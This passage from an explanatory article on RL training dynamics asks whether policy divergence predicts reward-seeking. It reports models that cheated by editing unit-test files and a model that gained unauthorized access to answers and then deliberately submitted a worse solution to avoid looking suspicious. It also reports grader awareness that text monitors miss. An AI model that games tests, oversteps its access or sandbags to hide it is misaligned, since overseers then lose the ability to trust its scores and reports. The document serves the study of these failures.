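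Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the original rate, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Further training changed how much the model's honesty depended on the grader.

Other kinds of monitoring would have missed some or all of this change. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the model discussed its grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, with little difference between the early and late checkpoints. Some awareness of grading never appears in the text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the response mentioned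 grading.

Concealing misbehavior could even lower the divergence. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. The submitted solution was probably closer to what an honest model would produce than a perfect answer would have been, although the model's reasoning and tool use were unusual.

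### One run and many runs

In their main results, Højmark and colleagues order the checkpoints by stage of training and do not give their divergences. Even if the divergence rose from each checkpoint to the next, that would be weak evidence that it tracks reward-seeking, because the amount of training also rose, as did, probably, the model's skill at coding. An unrelated quantity would have a 1 in 24 chance of rising steadily across four checkpoints. The team examined several alternative explanations, including longer reasoning and better recall of the documents, and concluded that none of them accounts for the trend. This supports the claim that reward-seeking increased during this run, but does not show whether a given number of nats predicts it in another.

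Evidence from other models shows how much runs can differ. The AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks judged by unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by modifying the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied the same documents to both models and compared each with its original version. Averaged over three opposing authorities, the gap in favor of the grader on one coding feature was:

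| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The two models learned the same kind of hack, but one became far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more. Some of the difference may come from the training documents, which were about OpenAI and may have had less effect on a model from another company.

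*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable answers. The effect did not replicate. This was one person's project during a course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result can mean the model did not absorb the documents. Still, it is the only one of these tests on a fully documented public training process, and it suggests this kind of training doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

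Olmo 3 would also be a good model for testing whether divergence predicts the behavioral gap, because anyone can compute the divergence between its published checkpoints. An adequate test would need many runs with different rewards, penalties and starting models, and would have to report the divergence and the behavioral gap for each. If runs with more divergence had larger gaps even after accounting for the amount of training, developers could use divergence as a warning. The o3 run provides only one trend, and the other models provide before-and-after comparisons without divergence measurements.

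### Why a trait spreads

Researchers have begun to study directly which features of training make a behavior more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these effects. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, with which biologists calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait.

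The central part of the equation is short. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response y by w(y), and s(y) is the level of some trait in that response, such as flattery. The average level of the trait then changes by

Cov(w, s)

the covariance of w and s under the old policy. A trait spreads if the responses that training favors tend to have it, even if the reward never refers to it. The divergence of the new policy from the old one is the old policy's average of w ln w. It depends on w but not on s, so it can't determine which traits spread.

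Suppose a reference model passes a grader half the time and flatters the user in 20% of its responses. Training raises the pass rate to 90% by making every passing response 1.8 times as likely and every failing one a fifth as likely. The outcome depends on where the flattery was to begin with:

| Flattery among the reference model's passing and failing responses | Flattery after training | KL (nats) |
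|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 28% | 0.37 |
| 10% and 30% | 12% | 0.37 |

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates the same thing in a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality and did not depend on the trait. Under GRPO with the same reward function throughout, traits positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

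Reward-seeking may spread for a related reason. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there, while a policy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to hypothesize that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when initial rarity and environment diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales. A behavior with a low starting probability takes many nats of divergence to make common, so if the toy model is right, diverse training can overcome the main protection that a limit on divergence offers.

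Developers can also estimate the covariance before training starts by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring each for reward and flattery, and checking whether the two scores are correlated. With GPT-4o, that would have meant checking whether the reward from user ratings favored flattering answers. The check has to continue during training because the covariance changes with the policy, and a strategy missing from the early samples doesn't affect it until the policy first produces it.
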